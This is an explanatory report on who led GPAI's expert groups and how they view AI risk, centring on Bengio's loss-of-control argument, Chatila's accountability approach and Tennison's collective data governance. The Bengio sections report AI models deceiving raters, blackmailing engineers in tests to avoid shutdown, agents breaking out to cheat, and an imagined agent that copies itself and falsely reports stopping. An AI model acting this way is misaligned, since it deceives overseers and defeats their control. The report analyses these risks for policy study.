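# The leaders of GPAI's expert groups and their views on AI risk

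## GPAI's expert posts and who held them

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an intergovernmental initiative that promotes the responsible development and use of AI. Fifteen founding members, including Canada, France, India, Japan, the United States and the European Union, launched it in June 2020. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has hosted its secretariat from the start. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* gives the current membership as 46 countries and the European Union. Members commit to the values in the OECD's 2019 AI Principles, but membership creates no legal obligations.

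The outside experts who worked alongside the governments formed the Multistakeholder Expert Group (MEG), led by a single chair. Most of the work took place in four working groups, each led by co-chairs. Responsible AI dealt with how to develop, use and govern AI so that people and institutions answer for its effects, and Data Governance with the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, share and use data. The other two were Future of Work, and Innovation and Commercialization. A subgroup on pandemic response began in July 2020 and joined the Responsible AI group in February 2022, according to the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI*.

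### How experts and their leaders got their posts

GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which its Council approved in revised form in Tokyo on 22 November, set out two ways to become an expert. Each member government could nominate up to three experts, and anyone with relevant expertise could apply by sending a CV and a statement of interest. The Steering Committee, with six seats for governments and six for experts, recommended candidates. The Executive Council, where every member government sat, then appointed them to unpaid, renewable three-year terms. The number of experts could not exceed six times the number of members, or 150 for the 25 members GPAI had in late 2022.

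Experts served as individuals rather than as representatives of an employer or a country, and they did not have to come from a member country. GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021), for example, lists Jack Clark with OpenAI, and its *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, which covers 2022, lists him with Anthropic. The experts' independence was limited because governments controlled appointments and the Executive Council could stop inviting an expert it judged to have acted against GPAI's shared values.

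The experts elected the MEG chair every year by majority vote, and a chair could be re-elected twice. Candidates had to come from science, industry, civil society, trade unions or international organisations, which excluded experts from the public sector. Scientists were a majority of the voters. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), they make up 56 per cent of the experts, compared with 21 per cent from industry, 8 per cent from civil society and 2 per cent from trade unions.

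Each working group elected its own co-chairs by simple majority for one-year terms. Any expert in the group could stand. Co-chairs, too, could be re-elected twice, or more often if nobody else was willing or able to do the job.

### What power the posts carried

The MEG chair had the stronger position because they also co-chaired the Steering Committee with the government that chaired GPAI's Council. The committee assigned experts to working groups and assembled the annual Work Plan from the groups' project proposals. If anyone objected to a decision, it needed a two-thirds majority, so when all twelve seats were filled, the six experts needed support from at least two governments to win a vote. The Work Plan then went to the Executive Council, which could refuse it. The MEG chair therefore had regular access to governments and some influence over the agenda, but governments made the final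 decision.

Working group co-chairs had less power. They could attend Steering Committee meetings only in the extended format, as observers, and the committee took no decisions in that format. They sat on the editorial committee for the MEG's annual report, but they could not veto their own group's papers. Each project had at least three project leads, all of whom had to approve its output.

The Terms also limited what the experts could work on. GPAI was to focus on applying AI and putting the OECD's principles into practice "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and it would not work on national defence. So if a working group's paper doesn't discuss military AI, or whether governments should halt some kinds of research, that is weak evidence about the co-chairs' own opinions. The experts could still work on risk, since the principles GPAI had to apply include robustness,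 security and safety. After ChatGPT appeared, the MEG took up the safety of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or code.

### Who held them, and when

Dates are easiest to establish for the MEG chair. Joanna Shields, of the British company BenevolentAI, wrote in the 2022 annual report that she had held the post "for the past two years". Inma Martinez, an independent technology adviser, succeeded her and reported a year later that she had been confirmed by acclamation for another year.

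GPAI named its working group members in reports for its annual summit but did not give appointment dates, so most changes can be dated only to the period between two reports. Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning researcher who founded the Mila institute in Montreal, and Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University signed the Responsible AI report as co-chairs in November 2021. A year later, Catherine Régis of the University of Montréal held Bengio's post. Bengio was still listed as an ordinary expert in 2022, but not in 2023. Jeni Tennison and Maja Bogataj Jančič are listed as Data Governance co-chairs in the 2022 and 2023 reports. Both pairs of co-chairs probably started in 2020, when the groups did.

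The Future of Work group changed leaders most often. Its first co-chairs were Yuko Harayama, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, and Wilhelm Bauer, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering in Germany. They introduced the group's work in a joint 2020 post, *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI’s work*. Three co-chairs signed the group's November 2021 report, GPAI (2021): Harayama, Bauer and Matthias Peissner, from Bauer's institute. By November 2022 the co-chairs were Peissner and Uday Desai, Harayama had become an ordinary expert, and Bauer was no longer listed. Peissner seems to have succeeded Bauer after a period of overlap, although GPAI's reports do not confirm it.

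The first Innovation and Commercialization co-chairs were Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, scientific adviser at the French association Hub France IA, and Jean-François Gagné, founder of the Canadian company Element AI. They introduced the group in a 2020 post, *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI’s work*, and GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Group Report* (2020) confirms their roles. Both also signed the November 2021 report, GPAI (2021), when Gagné was working at the software company ServiceNow. By the next report, GPAI (2022), Laurence Liew of AI Singapore had replaced Gagné. Soulié-Fogelman was still co-chair in 2023, her fourth year, although the 2022 Terms normally allowed only three. The count may have restarted when the Terms were revised.

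The record is least complete for 2024. Martinez's confirmation as MEG chair extended into that year, but the last dated list of co-chairs is from November 2023, and the only later sources are undated web pages. The OECD's *Working Group on Data Governance* lists two new co-chairs, Bertrand Monthubert and Shameek Kundu. It lists Bogataj Jančič as an ordinary expert and does not include Tennison. Its "current" projects date from 2024, so the change probably does too. The OECD's *Working Group on Innovation and Commercialisation* still lists Liew and Soulié-Fogelman, but it prints both names twice, so it may not be closely maintained. The OECD's pages for Responsible AI and Future of Work name no co-chairs.

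| Post | Holder | Institution | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG chair | Joanna Shields | BenevolentAI (UK) | About late 2020 to November 2022 | GPAI, MEG report for 2022 |
| MEG chair | Inma Martinez | Independent adviser (Spain) | From November 2022; confirmed in November 2023 for another year | GPAI and GPAI, MEG reports for 2022 and 2023 |
| Responsible AI co-chair | Yoshua Bengio | Mila (Canada) | Probably 2020, to at least November 2021 | GPAI, group report for 2021 |
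| Responsible AI co-chair | Raja Chatila | Sorbonne University (France) | Probably 2020, to at least November 2023 | GPAI, group report for 2021; GPAI, MEG report for 2023 |
| Responsible AI co-chair | Catherine Régis | University of Montréal (Canada) | By November 2022, to at least November 2023 | GPAI and GPAI, MEG reports for 2022 and 2023 |
| Data Governance co-chair | Jeni Tennison | Connected by Data (UK) | Probably 2020, to at least November 2023 | GPAI and GPAI, MEG reports for 2022 and 2023 |
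| Data Governance co-chair | Maja Bogataj Jančič | Intellectual Property Institute (Slovenia) | Probably 2020, to at least November 2023 | GPAI and GPAI, MEG reports for 2022 and 2023 |
| Data Governance co-chair | Bertrand Monthubert | National Council for Geolocated Information (France) | After November 2023 | OECD, undated list |
| Data Governance co-chair | Shameek Kundu | TruEra (Singapore) | After November 2023 | OECD, undated list |
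| Future of Work co-chair | Yuko Harayama | RIKEN (Japan) | 2020 to at least November 2021 | Harayama and Bauer; GPAI, group report for 2021 |
| Future of Work co-chair | Wilhelm Bauer | Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering (Germany) | 2020 to at least November 2021 | Harayama and Bauer; GPAI, group report for 2021 |
| Future of Work co-chair | Matthias Peissner | Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering (Germany) | By November 2021, to at least November 2023 | GPAI, group report for 2021; GPAI, MEG report for 2023 |
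| Future of Work co-chair | Uday Desai | Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad (India) | In post in 2022, out by November 2023 | GPAI and GPAI, MEG reports for 2022 and 2023 |
| Future of Work co-chair | Lucía Velasco | European University Institute (Spain) | By November 2023 | GPAI, MEG report for 2023 |
| Innovation and Commercialization co-chair | Françoise Soulié-Fogelman | Hub France IA (France) | 2020 to at least November 2023 | GPAI, group report for 2020; GPAI, MEG report for 2023 |
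| Innovation and Commercialization co-chair | Jean-François Gagné | Element AI, later ServiceNow (Canada) | 2020 to at least November 2021 | GPAI and GPAI, group reports for 2020 and 2021 |
| Innovation and Commercialization co-chair | Laurence Liew | AI Singapore (Singapore) | By November 2022, to at least November 2023 | GPAI, group report for 2022; GPAI, MEG report for 2023 |

Two of the sources for these names list members under the wrong group. The 2021 Responsible AI report lists the Responsible AI members under Data Governance, and Soulié-Fogelman and Gagné's post lists the Innovation members under Future of Work.

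### The merger of 2024

The old structure ended because a memorandum between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting GPAI's secretariat expired in December 2023 and talks on a replacement failed. Members gave themselves six more months. They then had to choose between a secretariat outside the OECD and a merger with the OECD's own AI work, and chose the merger in March 2024. GPAI (2024) set out the terms in a concept note that its Executive Council approved on 26 June. The OECD dates the public announcement to a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

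The integrated partnership kept the GPAI name. The MEG and the OECD's Network of Experts on AI merged into one Expert Community, which now has more than 500 members, compared with the MEG's 150 in 2023. Governments nominate the experts, the secretariat may invite others, and there are no fixed terms. The concept note does not include a chair of all the experts, so the post that Shields and Martinez had held disappeared.

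The merger gave co-chairs of the working groups more access to GPAI's governing bodies but less control over their groups' papers. They gained seats on the new Steering Group, which prepares decisions but does not make them, and they may speak but not vote in the Plenary, the governments' main working body. Under the 2022 Terms, experts were solely responsible for their group's papers. Under the concept note, the secretariat drafts a paper in consultation with the experts, and the Plenary must approve it before it can carry the GPAI logo. Experts can still run their own projects under an affiliated brand, once members have had three weeks to comment. Three nationally funded centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo support this work. The 2026 plan described in the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* includes nine such projects.

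Monthubert very probably still co-chairs the Data Governance group. Slides for a talk on 10 December 2025, Ekitia's *Data Spaces and Digital Commons*, describe the speaker as a co-chair of that group, chair of Ekitia (a French data-sharing association) and president of the CNIG (the French council for geolocated information). The slides' text gives no name, but GPAI and the OECD have listed Monthubert under both Ekitia and the CNIG. No source from around that date establishes who leads the other three groups.

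It is also unclear whether the groups still elect their leaders. Under the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), issued in the month of the merger, the secretariat nominates the co-chairs of the OECD's expert groups and consults governments and experts on the choice. If the former GPAI groups have adopted this practice, today's co-chairs lack the mandate from colleagues that Tennison and Chatila had. The title "co-chair" has also become ambiguous, because GPAI (2026), a summary of the Council's meeting that February, uses it for two ministers, Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of Korea.

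### Whose opinion is it?

The leaders' views on risk appear in three kinds of text, which deserve different weight. A signed foreword is good evidence of what a leader chose to say publicly while in the post. It is also a diplomatic document, addressed to the governments whose support the experts needed, and it usually ends with a request for that support. When two people signed a foreword, as Bengio and Chatila did in 2021, no statement in it can be attributed to only one of them.

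A group report is much weaker evidence of any one person's views. The 2022 Terms required a disclaimer on every GPAI output, and the one in GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2022) is typical: the contents "reflect the opinions of the GPAI Experts involved" and not necessarily those of GPAI's members. Project leads approved papers, so a co-chair may have had little to do with a given one. Chatila was closely involved in the Responsible AI group's climate project, which he co-led with Nicolas Miailhe in 2021, but three other experts led the group's project on social media.

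Personal statements, such as interviews, articles and talks, are the best guide to what someone thinks, and GPAI's limits on norms and defence did not apply to them, but their dates matter. Anything Bengio wrote about AI in 2023 came after Régis had taken over as co-chair, so it cannot be taken as the Responsible AI group's position in 2021.

The initials GPAI can also cause confusion because European Union texts use them for "general-purpose AI". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments for companies that build such models, had its own working groups, whose chairs included Bengio. A biography that mentions a "GPAI working group chair" may therefore refer to the EU code rather than the partnership. The year often helps tell them apart, because drafting of the code began only in autumn 2024, after the MEG had ceased to exist.

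## Loss of control and human responsibility: Yoshua Bengio and Raja Chatila

Yoshua Bengio is now one of the best-known scientists warning that people could lose control of AI. The GPAI reports and posts he signed with Raja Chatila in 2020 and 2021 deal with harms that people cause with AI, such as prejudice and misinformation, and with the lack of anyone to hold accountable. They do not warn about loss of control. Chatila's later work has stayed closer to the concerns in those documents than Bengio's has.

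### What the co-chairs wrote together

Bengio and Chatila wrote in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI* in 2020 that Canada and France had invited them to lead the Responsible AI group. The group's mandate was to promote responsible, human-centred AI in line with the UN Sustainable Development Goals, which are global targets on matters such as health and climate. For its first project, the co-chairs wanted a catalogue of others' existing work, covering methods for finding and reducing bias and tools for auditing AI systems on measures such as safety, robustness and accountability.

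The group hired The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, to compile it. The Future Society's *Areas for future action in responsible AI*, finished in November 2020, counts 214 initiatives from 38 countries and regions and analyses 30 of them in detail. One of the 30 is the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 guidelines from a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute. The Future Society noted that these principles were unusual in addressing longer-term issues that some other sets avoided. Yet none of its nine recommendations to GPAI concerns loss of control. It came closest when it suggested measuring whether a system behaves as expected and avoids "corner solutions", meaning extreme ways of satisfying a goal.

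In their foreword to GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020), the co-chairs warned of harm if people developed or used AI "in careless or devious ways". The report names misinformation, manipulation through advertising and social media, the exclusion of vulnerable groups and the reinforcement of existing prejudices. It does not mention loss of control, even under the heading "Long-Term Vision".

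It does not appear in the 2021 report either. That year the group concentrated on climate change and social media, and the social media project was closest to Bengio's later concerns. A recommender system, the software that picks what each user sees, learns from a user's behaviour and also shapes it. GPAI's experts reviewed theoretical models in which this loop pushes people towards narrow pockets of content, but found the evidence of harmful effects in practice "very mixed". They proposed that governments work with companies on experiments that give different groups of users different versions of the software. The group therefore studied AI that influences people in ways nobody planned, but treated this as something to measure and regulate.

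GPAI's limited remit partly explains the silence about loss of control, but Bengio's beliefs at the time explain more of it. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) admitted that he had long played down colleagues' warnings. He had assumed that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote and that others would fix them. The subject was known in the group, since one of its observers, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, had published a book about it in 2019. Bengio changed course after the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, by which time Catherine Régis had taken over as co-chair.

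### Bengio's argument for precaution

The case that Bengio has made since 2023 has five steps:

1. AI systems may come to match people in most kinds of thinking, and then exceed them.
2. Systems that pursue goals may come to protect themselves or deceive people, even if nobody intends it.
3. Nobody yet knows how to prevent this reliably.
4. Competition between companies and between countries discourages caution.
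5. The possible harm is so great that governments should require strong precautions now.

In the essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023), Bengio based his claim that AI may overtake people on two hypotheses. The first is that the brain is a biological machine, so a machine with human-level intelligence is possible. The second is that a computer that could learn as well as a person would have further advantages, such as reading far more and copying what it has learned to other computers. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades. The argument does not depend on these dates, since a later arrival would only leave more time to prepare.

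Bengio explains how self-preservation and deception could arise in AI models most fully in a blog post of September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Developers first train a model to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. People with goals wrote that text, so the model picks up patterns of goal-seeking from it. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely. They reward it for correct answers, for completing tasks with software tools, and for behaviour that human raters like. But raters can only judge what they see, so a model can also score well by flattering or misleading them.

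Self-preservation could arise in a similar way. Staying in operation and gaining control over one's surroundings help with almost any goal, so a system may pursue these, which researchers call instrumental goals, without being told to. Larger models that train for longer get better at finding ways to reach their goals, so Bengio expects such misbehaviour to become more severe unless developers change how they train models.

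Some people object that this treats software as if it had desires. Bengio replies that "seek" and "try" are shorthand, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight. The argument is about what systems do and does not depend on their being conscious.

Another objection is that the worst behaviour has occurred in artificial tests. Anthropic found, for example, that its Claude model would try to blackmail engineers in some test scenarios to avoid being shut down (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). Events in the summer of 2026 weakened this objection. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026), an AFP interview, reports OpenAI's disclosure that a group of AI agents, software that can act without step-by-step instructions, had broken into the software platform Hugging Face in July. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and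 OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that a British evaluation had found agents taking unauthorised actions online.

These incidents are strong evidence that agents sometimes break rules and hide it, but weaker evidence of self-preservation. Bengio says the agents escaped their confinement to cheat on their assigned tasks. Training for high scores could produce this behaviour without any tendency towards survival. Bengio presents the explanations as hypotheses, which seems right.

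Bengio addresses whether anyone can prevent such behaviour by comparing training an AI to raising a tiger cub. The World Economic Forum (2026) quotes him as saying that the trainer chooses the cub's experiences but cannot know whether the adult will be friendly. Goldman notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bengio worries mainly about more capable systems built by the same methods.

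The International AI Safety Reports draw more cautious conclusions than Bengio, who chairs them. About 100 experts contribute to each, so the findings are collective. The first report, in January 2025, recorded wide disagreement, with some experts considering loss of control implausible and others considering it likely. The second, in February 2026, found that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests less reliable. Both reports summarise evidence for governments and leave policy choices to them. The second was published before the incidents of that summer, so it does not assess their significance.

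In his claim about competition, Bengio is also replying to the companies, which present themselves as trapped in a race. They argue that the United States must develop AI that can improve itself before China does, and each American company believes that only it would use such a system morally. Bengio rejects these arguments in the October letter because he thinks neither country nor any of the companies is ready to build AI safely. A few weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he had called the race "the product of choices" and insisted that the companies could slow down.

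That is true, but it does not show that any one company would be wise to stop alone. Bengio himself cites the United States' 1946 offer to place the atomic bomb under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. His proposed treaties and licences take account of this difficulty, since they would bind competitors together. His appeal to company staff is harder to defend on the same grounds. He asks those who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies because safety teams are not, in his view, slowing the race enough, though he concedes that staff there have far more information and resources than the public does.

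Bengio wants developers to have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy. He would also require them to hold a licence, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, carry liability insurance and report every security incident. His case for these measures includes harms short of extinction. The Korea Times quotes him calling the destruction of humanity "an extreme" and adding that shutting down a banking system would also be very serious.

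In his October letter, Bengio goes further and states that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. This standard is difficult to apply. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power accept very small risks because only a ban on the activity would remove them all. The harm Bengio fears would justify a far stricter limit, but somebody would still have to set it. Licensing could also favour the few companies that can afford to comply, and Bengio himself lists concentration of power as a global threat alongside loss of control and catastrophic misuse.

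Bengio has already helped write rules of this kind. For the EU's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, he chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce the most serious risks. The code's safety chapter lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies must assess for their most advanced models if they choose to sign. Several groups of experts drafted the text, so it is not a statement of Bengio's personal views.

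### Scientist AI and LawZero

Bengio's technical proposal is to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals. He and his colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and called it Scientist AI. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts take uncertainty into account.

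In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained the core component, which he calls the predictor. A user enters a statement, along with any other statements to take as given, and the predictor returns the probability that the statement is true. Developers would train it much as they train other neural networks, by adjusting it in small steps to improve a score. The score would be highest for a predictor that fits the data and has a short description, so needless complexity would lower it. Pleasing a user or completing a task would not improve the score.

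An ideal predictor would not rely on its favourite theory. To estimate whether an action would cause harm, it would average over all of them:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one theory is 90 per cent likely to be right, and under it an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm. A rival theory is 10 per cent likely to be right, and under it the chance is 30 per cent. The weighted average is about 3.1 per cent. If the limit were 1 per cent, the system would block the action, but a system that used only the more likely theory would allow it. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed that Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for other AI in this way. An agent would suggest actions, and the predictor would estimate their risks before the agent could carry them out.

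An obvious weakness of the design is that anyone could ask a good predictor which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer and ask again. The predictor and its user would then together act as an agent. Bengio acknowledged to Goldman that even a safe method could do harm "in the wrong hands". The guardrail also depends on accurate predictions about new situations, which are the hardest to make.

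Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to do this research. In *Introducing LawZero*, he said he was responding to growing evidence that leading models deceive, cheat and try to preserve themselves. He also listed algorithmic bias, one of his concerns during his GPAI years, among the dangers LawZero should reduce. LawZero's board includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Its task includes keeping the technology from becoming what Bengio calls "a tool of domination".

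The practical objections are about money and time. LawZero's early funding of $30 million would pay for about 18 months of basic research, while OpenAI and Anthropic spend tens of billions a year, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. In September 2026 Canada and Germany added C$300 million (US$216 million). This funding makes LawZero a serious research organisation, but it is still far smaller than the companies whose methods it hopes to replace. In October Bengio still described LawZero as being on a path towards safe AI, and asked for more time and people.

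Bengio told Goldman in January 2026 that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier, with no idea how to solve the problem, and that his optimism had since risen "by a big margin". By September he was warning that humanity was losing control, and CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* followed in November. He has grown more confident that safe AI is technically possible, but he is alarmed that companies and governments may not allow enough time to build it.

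### Chatila on who must answer

In *Toward Self-Aware Robots* (2018), the roboticist Chatila and colleagues called robots "zombies" that carry out tasks without understanding what they are doing. Such a machine cannot make amends or meaningfully explain itself, and a penalty means nothing to it. Chatila therefore places responsibility on the people who design and deploy AI, and on the institutions that permit its use.

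Chatila has worked on turning this into rules for engineers and companies. He chaired an ethics initiative at the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, which published *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019. *Ethically Aligned Design* advised against giving AI systems legal personhood for now, and asked that people always be able to discover the basis of a system's decision. If the law treated an AI system as a person, a company could try to shift the blame to the system, which owns nothing. And if people can't reconstruct a decision, they can't show whose mistake it was.

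Chatila also belonged to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines included human oversight and accountability among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The group turned the requirements into a checklist companies could use to assess their own systems, and more than 350 organisations and individuals tested it. The Future Society judged the effect of the revised checklist unclear. Companies have an interest in giving themselves a good result, so self-assessment is a weak form of accountability unless an outsider can check the answers.

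The Future Society gives a stricter version in its report for GPAI. It asks developers and operators to make their systems traceable, so that investigators can tell whether a problem came from bad luck, negligence or malice and identify who must answer for it. Chatila, but not Bengio, sat on the committee that supervised the report. The passage fits Chatila's other work, but The Future Society worked independently and he may not have shaped the wording.

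In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a difficulty for this approach, which he called a responsibility gap. If a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do, and blaming them for its actions may seem unfair. A reply in keeping with Chatila's position is that releasing an unpredictable machine is itself a decision, and people can answer for that. Bengio likewise denies that explaining why agents misbehave excuses developers, because the behaviour results from the path the developers have chosen.

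Chatila's view of general AI and extinction is less clear. The EU expert group's guidelines treated superintelligence as a hypothetical long-term concern and noted that many people thought it unrealistic, but the guidelines were a compromise among some 50 members. *Trustworthy AI* (2021), a chapter Chatila wrote with Russell and others, warned that the goals a learning system optimises may not match the values its designers had in mind, which is close to the problem Bengio describes. Chatila can thus doubt that machines understand anything and still think them dangerous, since a system can pursue the wrong goal without understanding anything.

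### Catherine Régis

Régis, a law professor, served on the same supervisory committee as Chatila in 2020 and later co-chaired the group with him. Their joint foreword in GPAI's 2022 report gives priority to climate change, health and human rights, with particular attention to gender equality and people with disabilities. GPAI's governments had the same priorities, so the foreword reveals little about Régis's own views.

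Régis has since moved closer to safety research. She and the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot became co-directors of the research programme that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Her role shows that she considers AI safety worth studying, but not whether she shares Bengio's fear of extinction.

### Who signed the two statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter also asked whether society should risk losing control of its civilisation. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

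Bengio signed both. Chatila signed the March letter while he was a GPAI co-chair, which is the best evidence that he took the dangers of advanced AI seriously enough to want a pause. But the letter also raised misinformation and job losses, so his signature does not show that he shares Bengio's view of extinction. It is unclear whether any of the other 15 leaders in the table of posts signed either text. The March letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a missing name would in any case be poor evidence of disagreement.

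### An illustration: an agent evades a shutdown

An imaginary case shows how the two approaches differ. A freight company uses an AI agent to book lorries, and a manager orders it to shut down after a series of odd bookings. The agent reports that it has stopped, but it has copied itself to a rented server and keeps booking lorries because its training rewarded completed deliveries.

On Chatila's account, the agent is not responsible for any of this. The developer must answer for training a system that evades instructions and for what it told customers about the danger. The freight company must answer for giving the agent the means to rent servers and for failing to monitor it. Any regulator that approved the system must explain what evidence it relied on. The manager, who gave a clear order and received a false report, probably bears little blame.

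None of this stops the agent. To regain control, someone has to find the copy, cancel its passwords and payments, and get the server's owner to switch it off. A capable agent might make several copies, and in a World Economic Forum podcast Bengio warned of a situation in which people "could not just pull the plug". The agent might also falsify its records, leaving investigators unable to trace responsibility. Chatila's approach therefore depends on people keeping some control.

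Accountability can still prevent the next case, because a developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to test its agents properly, and an insurer has a reason to insist on testing. These incentives work for lost freight but not for a catastrophe that no company could pay for, or that leaves nobody to claim compensation, which is why Bengio wants proof of safety before deployment.

Bengio's guardrail might have blocked the agent when it first tried to copy itself. But it would have to check every action the agent could take, and someone would have to decide how much risk to allow. If the freight company raised the limit because the guardrail was delaying deliveries, any resulting failure would again be a human one, and Chatila's question of who must answer for it would apply again.

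## A say over data and work: Jeni Tennison, Maja Bogataj Jančič, Yuko Harayama and Wilhelm Bauer

Suppose the freight company's software had worked as intended and sent lorries down residential streets to save time. Residents would face more noise, pollution and danger because of a decision they had no part in, even though there was no privacy breach or technical fault. Harm of this kind can come from how organisations gather and use data, or from how employers bring AI into a workplace. GPAI's Data Governance and Future of Work groups both dealt with it.

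### Tennison's case against leaving data to individuals

Jeni Tennison has a PhD in AI and ran the Open Data Institute, a British organisation that promotes trustworthy data sharing. She recalls in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on data governance* (2020) that the UK government asked her to co-chair the Data Governance group. In March 2022 she founded Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a powerful say over data and AI. She wrote in *Why this? Why now?* (2022) that she founded it because data and AI "are not working for us at the moment".

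Data protection law relies heavily on notice and consent. An organisation explains what it will do with someone's data, and the person agrees or refuses. In *We need a more collective approach to data governance*, Tennison (2022) begins her criticism of this approach with how hard it is to make that choice. When she set up an email account, she had to decide which of Google's "smart features" to turn on. Despite her expertise, she could not tell how her choices would affect the people she wrote to or Google's position in the market. Most people know less than she does, and companies often design their screens to steer users towards agreeing.

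Better information would not solve the problem, because data about one person reveals things about others. A DNA test reveals something about the customer's relatives, who were not asked. A bank can judge a loan applicant by how similar people have behaved, so refusing to share data protects an individual less if many similar people share theirs. The use of data also affects democracy, the economy and the environment, which nobody can weigh while clicking through a settings page. In *If we accept that individual consent for handling personal data is not working, what are the alternatives?*, Tennison (2020) compared this to the climate crisis, where it is also unfair to hold individuals responsible for systemic effects.

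Tennison would keep individual choice but let communities help set its limits. She compares this to food safety, where labels help shoppers choose but the law guarantees basic protections. Communities could take part through citizens' juries, ethics boards or data trusts, institutions that make decisions about data for a group. In notes from July, Tennison (2022) separated two terms she had used loosely. "Collective" governance concerns whose interests count, while "democratic" governance concerns how much power communities have over decisions. A company could claim to serve the public's interests without asking the public, which would satisfy only the "collective" part.

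Tennison argued much of this while she was a GPAI co-chair, but on behalf of Connected by Data. In *Collective, democratic and just*, Tennison (2023) presented the argument to an international roundtable on digital rights and criticised data laws around the world for concentrating on harm to individuals.

Equality and consumer law might already protect communities where individual consent fails, in which case they would not need new rights. Tennison (2024) addressed this objection in *Developing a Framework for Collective Data Rights*. Connected by Data had commissioned AWO, a law firm and consultancy, to apply UK law to three imaginary cases in which an algorithm harms people without using data about them.

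In one case, London's Metropolitan Police uses anonymised crime and arrest records to decide where to patrol. The system sends more officers to areas with many past arrests, which have an unusually large share of ethnic minority residents, and the officers stop and search people there. AWO concluded that the police would have to consider the effect on equality but could lawfully go ahead. Residents could not veto the system and might never learn that it existed. If they found out, they would have three months to ask a court to review it, would need at least £20,000 to £30,000, and would receive no damages if they won.

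In another case, a train company's algorithm raises fares on busy commuter routes. The company could probably defend any indirect discrimination as a proportionate way to even out demand. Connected by Data and AWO chose cases with the potential for clear injustice, so the cases show that UK law has gaps but not how many people those gaps harm.

Tennison proposed three immediate changes to the law:

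- Organisations should assess how a system will affect communities, and consult everyone affected rather than only the people whose data they use.
- Groups should be able to seek redress for harms that are too small for any one person to pursue.
- Organisations should disclose more about their systems and the effects on society.

Tennison also acknowledged the worry that collective rights could weaken individual ones or empower an unjust group. Her example of navigation software shows how interests can conflict. Some councils have kept through-traffic out of residential areas, which helps residents but may hurt local businesses. She distinguishes the whole affected community from the groups within it that suffer most. That makes such conflicts easier to see, but someone still has to decide whose interests should prevail.

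At a meeting in March 2024, Tennison described Connected by Data's efforts to influence a UK data protection bill and future AI regulation (Connected by Data, 2024). The organisation had made its best-known attempt to put her ideas into practice a few months earlier.

### The People's Panel on AI

In November 2023 the UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Gavin Freeguard (2023) wrote in *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* that many people in civil society, industry and academia had criticised its narrow focus on "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. Freeguard ran a workshop for Connected by Data where participants drew up their own agenda for the summit.

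Connected by Data also organised a People's Panel on AI. Its *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 2* (2023) said that the Sortition Foundation, which recruits people by lottery, would select 12 members of the public. Tennison and Davies, in *Let's give people power over AI*, put the final number at 11. The selection reflected the country's mix of ages, genders, ethnicities and regions, and included people with different levels of familiarity with AI. Over four days the members attended public events held alongside the summit, questioned experts and tried AI tools. According to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), they also watched a recording of the summit's closing session, in which its working groups reported their conclusions.

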